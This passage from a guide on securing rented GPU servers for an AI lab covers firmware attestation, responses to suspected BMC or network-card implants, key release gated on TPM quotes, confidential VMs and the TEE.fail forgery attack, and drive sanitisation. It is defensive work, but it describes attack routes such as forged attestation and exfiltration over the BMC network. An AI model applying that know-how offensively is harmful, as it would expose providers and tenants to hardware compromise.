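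| Handover | Network-card and DPU attestation | Each card, through a BMC | Altered card firmware | Settings that the card doesn't measure | Verifiable with the lab's nonce, otherwise provider-attested |
| Handover | Host BMC attestation | A separate root-of-trust chip, where supported | An altered BMC image | Code in a saved configuration | Verifiable with the lab's nonce, but often unavailable |
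| Before loading | Key release | The lab's key server | Sending keys to a server that failed a check | Implants in unmeasured parts | Verifiable |
| During the lease | Repeated attestation | The TPM and GPUs | Later changes to measured code | Changes made only in memory | Verifiable |
| On return | Sanitisation | Certificates and cleanup reports, from the provider | Drives that the provider forgot | False erasure reports from a drive | Provider-attested |

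### Before signing

Eclypsium advises customers to evaluate a test system for firmware vulnerabilities before they invest heavily in a provider. A lab can learn more by asking specific questions and putting the answers in the contract:

- Which components do you reflash after every lease, by what route, and do you do it even when the version is already correct?
- Which channels between the host and the BMC do you close on this server model, and since when?
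- Which attestation results do you keep, does a bad measurement keep a server out of use, and will you submit our nonces to parts we can't reach?
- When did each server enter service, how many tenants has it had, and which parts have you replaced?
- May we, or an outside firm, read the flash chips of a few servers and examine any server that fails a check?

A provider can answer the question about history with dates and serial numbers, without naming its earlier customers.

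A sufficient answer to the first question might be: "After every lease, we overwrite the BMC, UEFI, GPU, network-card and DPU firmware, whatever version they report. A separate root-of-trust card writes the BMC image. We don't reflash drives or power supplies. You will get a dated record for each serial number." In this invented answer, the provider specifies which parts it cleans, how it cleans them and which parts it doesn't reflash.

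A provider might evasively answer, "Every server goes through our comprehensive sanitisation process and runs the latest approved firmware." A provider that only erased drives and compared version numbers could truthfully say this. The lab could then ask to see the record of one server's most recent return.

If the provider uses NICo, the lab can ask for the cleanup report and the history of the machine's states. According to NVIDIA, NICo keeps this history, and its cleanup report gives separate results for the drives, the memory-overwrite setting and the InfiniBand devices. The lab can also ask for the record NVIDIA tells operators to make after a manual reflash, which should show which machine they treated, why, who did the work and what evidence they used to approve the machine's return. If a provider says it reflashes but can't produce any such record, the lab has little reason to believe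 it.

With the provider's written permission, a lab could also repeat the Cloudborne test on a small scale. It would make an agreed, harmless change, return the server, and look for the change when it could rent the same machine again. If the change survived, the lab would know that the cleaning had missed it, but if it disappeared, the lab would know only that the provider had cleaned that part of that server.

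The contract should also require the provider, after a failed check, to supply a replacement within a fixed time and keep the suspect server unaltered until someone has examined it. Cyber Security News' *AI Data Center Security Checklist* (2026) recommends agreeing on how quickly suppliers must report new vulnerabilities.

### At handover

The provider should supply the serial numbers of each server's chassis, GPUs and network cards, along with its TPM's public key. The lab compares these with what it can see from the operating system and keeps a copy so that it can recognise the server if it rents it again. Comparing the serial numbers will reveal a missing or swapped part, but not altered firmware.

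Next, the lab lists the firmware versions. Versions read from inside the host are weak evidence, because a tool in the operating system gets each number from the component's own firmware. An implant in that firmware can report a false number, as iLOBleed did, and altered UEFI firmware or drivers might change the number before it reaches the tool.

A wrong firmware version is worth investigating, even though a correct one proves little. Cisco (2026), in its guide to the eight-GPU UCS C880A M8 server, tells administrators to check that the processors, memory, storage and PCIe devices visible from the operating system match the BMC's inventory. A mismatch could be a fault, a mistake or a badly made implant.

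The BMC on Cisco's server keeps an audit log of logins and administrator actions, and separate logs for hardware events, its own services, the UEFI firmware and the GPU baseboard. A tenant usually can't open these logs, but the provider can export them or show them by sharing a screen. The lab should look for unexplained accounts and for logins after the provider finished cleaning. If a log contains entries from an earlier lease, the provider didn't clear it. Clearing a log also destroys evidence, so the provider should keep a private copy.

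The lab can then collect the signed evidence. For the UEFI firmware and boot code, it sends each server's TPM a nonce and checks the quote with its own verifier. A bare-metal tenant can attest Blackwell GPUs directly with NVIDIA's Corelib library, although much of NVIDIA's attestation software is designed for confidential virtual machines. According to NVIDIA's *Getting Started*, this takes root access and version 1.1 or later of the attestation software. Tenants with the older H100 or H200 still need the confidential set-up.

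The lab should check the GPU reports on a machine outside the provider's cloud, because a compromised host could simply print "success". NVIDIA's command-line tool, nvattest, allows this because it accepts evidence from saved files. The result must show that the measurements match the reference values and that the nonce matches, two fields listed in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*. The lab should also confirm that every GPU has a different certificate, since a repeated one would mean that two reports came from the same GPU.

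For network cards and DPUs, the provider has to send the lab's nonce through a BMC and return the signed reports. NVIDIA says a DPU's BMC records each request in its event log, which could help a provider show when it ran earlier checks.

### An example with 16 servers

Suppose a lab rents 16 servers like Cisco's, each with eight NVIDIA B300 (Blackwell) GPUs, eight ConnectX-8 network cards and two more cards, assumed here to be BlueField-3 DPUs. The BMC in Cisco's guide lists 70 firmware entries per server, or 1,120 across all 16. The next table shows the number of main parts and of signed reports they can produce, assuming one TPM per server and no attestation for the host BMC.

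| Part | Per server | In 16 servers | Signed reports | Who collects them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 8 | 128 | 128 | Lab |
| TPMs | 1 | 16 | 16 | Lab |
| ConnectX-8 cards | 8 | 128 | 128 | Provider |
| BlueField-3 DPUs | 2 | 32 | 64, including one for each DPU's BMC | Provider |
| Host and GPU-baseboard BMCs | 2 | 32 | None | |
| Power supplies | 12 | 192 | None | |
| Total | | | 336 | |

The lab can collect 144 reports itself and depends on the provider for the other 192. For parts without a signed report, including the drives, the lab has only version numbers and the provider's records.

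Some reports will probably fail even if nobody has attacked the servers. If one report in 200 fails for an innocent reason, the lab has an 81 percent chance of seeing at least one failure among the 336 (1 - 0.995^336). It therefore needs a procedure for investigating each failure without assuming it was caused by an attack.

In this example, 335 reports match and one, from a ConnectX-8 card in server 11, doesn't. Its signature and nonce are valid, but its firmware hash isn't on the lab's approved list.

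### Telling an unlisted update from an implant

The lab's list may be out of date. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1* lists UEFI firmware 1.7.8 and BMC firmware 26.03.03 for that server, while Version 26.07.1 of the guide lists 1.8.0 and 26.06.24. A lab still using the older list would flag both new versions on a properly updated server.

The lab first asks the provider whether an update is in progress, then repeats the check with a new nonce. NVIDIA notes that two switches on the same tray can briefly run different versions during an update, and the same could happen with network cards.

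If the result stays the same, the lab looks for the hash in NVIDIA's public reference service. The IETF wiki page shows how to download a list of every entry, so the lab can find versions that NVIDIA published after the lab made its own list. The lab also asks the provider for the record of work on server 11, because a technician may have replaced the card last week with one that has newer firmware.

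| What the lab finds | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA lists the hash under a newer version, and the provider has a matching work record | Unlisted legitimate update | Add the version to the approved list and repeat the check |
| NVIDIA lists the hash under an older version, and nobody can explain it | Possible downgrade by a former tenant | Quarantine the server and investigate its other parts |
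| NVIDIA doesn't list the hash and can't identify the image | Suspected implant | Quarantine the server and preserve the evidence |

A second person at the lab should approve any addition to the list, because if someone adds firmware by mistake, later checks will accept it on every server.

An unexpected UEFI measurement is harder to resolve because most manufacturers don't publish reference values. The lab can compare server 11 with the other 15. If the provider says server 11 has a newer firmware version, it can install that version from the manufacturer's original file on a spare machine and measure it. Matching measurements with the same settings would support the provider's explanation.

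### Responding to a suspected implant

If nobody can explain the hash, the lab withholds all keys from server 11. The provider disconnects it from the other servers and from the shared management network but leaves it running to preserve the TPM's registers and any code held only in memory.

The lab saves the signed report with its nonce and certificates so an outside investigator can verify it later. The provider downloads the BMC's logs, as Cisco warns administrators to do before clearing them. A technician can then copy the contents of the flash chips with an external programmer, if the hardware permits it.

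A provider may prefer to reflash the server and hand it back. NVIDIA estimates that updating a DGX B200 takes about 85 minutes for the main tray, with parts updated one at a time, and another 11 minutes for the GPU tray. Reflashing would be reasonable if the firmware were a legitimate but unwanted version, but after a suspected implant it would destroy evidence and might leave a second implant in a part that the update didn't cover.

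The lab should instead get a replacement server with a different chassis serial number, preferably one that the original server's former tenants never used. The replacement must pass all 21 signed checks before it joins the other 15 servers. The lab should also repeat the checks on those 15, because an implant in one BMC may have spread over the management network. Other customers could be at risk too, so the provider should trace which servers the former tenants held.

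Finally, the lab cancels any secrets that server 11 could have accessed and creates new ones on a machine outside the cluster. At handover, the secrets to replace might be only an administrator's login key and a token for downloading the operating system.

If the failure had appeared in the middle of the lease, the list would be much longer, including storage keys, logins for other servers and code repositories, and anything else that had been in the server's memory. The lab would also have to assume that someone had copied the weights, which changing keys wouldn't undo.

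### Before loading weights or keys

The lab can enforce its checks by keeping its decryption keys on a key server outside the provider's cloud. A rented server receives the encrypted weights first, then requests the key. The key server releases it only if the TPM quote comes from a registered TPM, every measurement is on the approved list and the GPUs have passed their checks. If a check fails, the server has only encrypted files. Bolted delivered its disk and network keys in much the same way.

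Each server should have its own keys, which should expire within a day or so unless the server passes the checks again. The lab can then cut off one server without interrupting the others. This doesn't protect against an implant in a part that the checks don't measure. Such an implant could wait until the keys and weights were in memory.

Encryption limits what such an implant can read. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues suggest encrypting local drives with keys kept only in memory, so that an altered drive handles encrypted data and the keys disappear when the server loses power. In their tests, disk encryption could sustain about 1 gigabyte per second for reads and 0.8 for writes, probably too slow to load very large models on current hardware without further tuning.

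Network encryption caused a larger slowdown, cutting throughput almost in half on a 10-gigabit network even with hardware acceleration. Letting the network cards do the encryption would reduce the slowdown, but the cards would then hold the keys, so an implant in a card could still read the traffic.

A limit on outgoing traffic can protect against theft by an implant the lab never finds. Copying 1 terabyte of weights takes a little over two hours at 1 gigabit per second, but more than nine days at 10 megabits per second. The lab can ask the provider to enforce the limit outside the server. The provider also has to restrict the out-of-band network, since an implant in the BMC could otherwise send the data that way.

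A lab can also use longer leases so that it receives servers other people have used less often. If it rents 16 servers on monthly leases and gets different machines each time, it goes through 192 handovers a year, compared with 16 on yearly leases. With implants in 0.05 percent of servers, as in the earlier illustrative estimate, its chance of receiving at least one rises from 0.8 percent to about 9 percent. A reserved pool with spare servers that nobody else may rent prevents replacements from adding to the risk. However, a long lease gives any implant already present longer to act. The provider may also postpone firmware updates until the lease ends, so the contract should allow for maintenance.

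### Confidential virtual machines on a rented host

A lab can install its own hypervisor on the rented server and run its work in a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, and the processor and GPU encrypt the data they exchange. The secrecy of the lab's data then no longer depends on trusting the host's operating system, the hypervisor, the UEFI firmware, the BMC, the drives or the network cards. A BMC implant that read the host's memory would get encrypted data, although it could still shut the server down.

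The lab still has to trust the processor and the GPU, including their internal firmware and the companies that sign it. It also has to trust its own software inside the virtual machine. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an independent study, explains that AI applications can run unmodified but that the drivers, the CUDA runtime and the GPU hardware need special support.

Only some servers support confidential computing. The processor needs AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX, which isolate virtual machines. For servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs, NVIDIA offers Protected PCIe mode, which Cyber Security News says requires GPU-baseboard firmware 1.7.0 or later and a driver that supports CUDA 12.8 or later. This mode encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but not traffic between the GPUs. Newer GPUs such as the B200 also support confidential computing.

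A lab should check the exact configuration, because support for a GPU model doesn't mean every arrangement works. For example, in one set-up that NVIDIA has validated, a Dell server has eight RTX Pro 6000 GPUs but each virtual machine gets only one. A lab training across many servers should also test the speed, since confidential computing is meant to block the direct access to GPU memory that network cards use in fast clusters.

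The provider also has to help, because NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* makes the hardware administrator responsible for the necessary UEFI settings, and on a rented server the provider has that role. It should turn these settings on before it locks the UEFI configuration for the lease.

In October 2025, a team from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed *TEE.fail*, an attack that breaks these protections on recent Intel and AMD servers. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker places a device between the processor and its memory, records the traffic and recovers secret keys, including those that sign attestation reports. With those keys, an attacker can also make AI work appear to run inside NVIDIA's protections when it is running outside them. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that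 the researchers forged a TDX quote that passed at Intel's highest trust level. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks out of scope and plan no firmware fix.

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) notes that the attacker must also compromise the operating system's kernel. A former tenant would already control the operating system during its own lease, but would rarely have physical access to the provider's server. However, an attacker could extract keys from their own machine and use them to forge reports from an implanted server elsewhere. To reduce this risk, the lab should accept reports only from the processors the provider listed at handover. This doesn't help against a dishonest employee who can open the lab's own servers.

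Some attacks need no physical access. In February 2025, Google disclosed a flaw in how AMD processors checked updates to their microcode, the low-level instructions inside the chip. Someone with administrator rights on the host could install malicious microcode and defeat SEV-SNP. AMD fixed the flaw. Its attestation reports include the security version of the processor's firmware, so the lab's key server should refuse any processor without the fix.

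Confidential computing is still worth using where the hardware supports it, despite these breaks, because an attacker with only a BMC implant would need another flaw to read the weights.

### During the lease

The lab should repeat its TPM and GPU checks on a schedule. NVIDIA offers its Fleet Intelligence service free to cloud tenants as well as owners. The service's open-source agent collects GPU evidence on the host, and NVIDIA checks that evidence daily or on demand. The service can attest Blackwell GPUs and the newer Vera Rubin generation, but not Hopper GPUs such as the H100. It sends NVIDIA information about the lab's machines, so a lab that wants to keep this private could run nvattest itself instead.

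The lab should run a full set of checks after any repair, firmware update or unexplained restart. A technician may have installed a part from another customer's server or left lockdown off. The lab should withdraw the server's keys before planned maintenance and treat the machine as a new delivery afterwards.

The lab also has to follow security advisories and remove vulnerable firmware versions from its approved list, or servers running them will still pass.

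If a server fails a check during the lease, the lab should first revoke its keys and isolate it. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues also suggest immediately restarting it into a known good state, which erases the server's memory. That may be sensible after an ordinary software break-in, but if the lab suspects a firmware implant, it should preserve the evidence before restarting.

### Returning the servers

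Before returning a server, the lab copies any logs it needs and takes a final set of signed measurements. These show the state of the measured firmware when the lab last controlled it, which could matter if the next tenant finds an implant.

The lab then destroys the drives' encryption keys, including any backups. If it encrypted the drives from the start, nobody can read what remains on them, even if a drive falsely reports a successful erase. The lab should still erase the drives with the manufacturer's command, in case a program wrote unencrypted data. It also resets any network-card or UEFI settings it changed and revokes the server's logins, certificates and access tokens.

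Weights and keys may also exist outside the server, so the lab has to delete its operating system images, snapshots and network storage from the provider's systems, and ask the provider to delete saved console output. The lab then shuts the server down, and the provider should disconnect the power completely to clear the memory.

The lab should ask the provider for a certificate of erasure that lists each drive by serial number. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) is the current US standard and replaced a 2014 version that older contracts may still cite. Blancco, which sells erasure software, explains that the new version distinguishes between verification, which confirms that the erasure finished, and validation, which confirms that it removed the data. A certificate that records only that the erase command succeeded provides verification but not validation.

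The lab should also ask for the cleanup report and a list of exceptions. NVIDIA's checklist for NICo lets a server return to the pool after a failed drive cleanup if there is "an approved exception", so the lab needs to know whether any of its drives received one. If the provider removed a drive during the lease because of a fault, the lab should request a separate certificate of erasure or destruction, since the final cleanup won't cover that drive.
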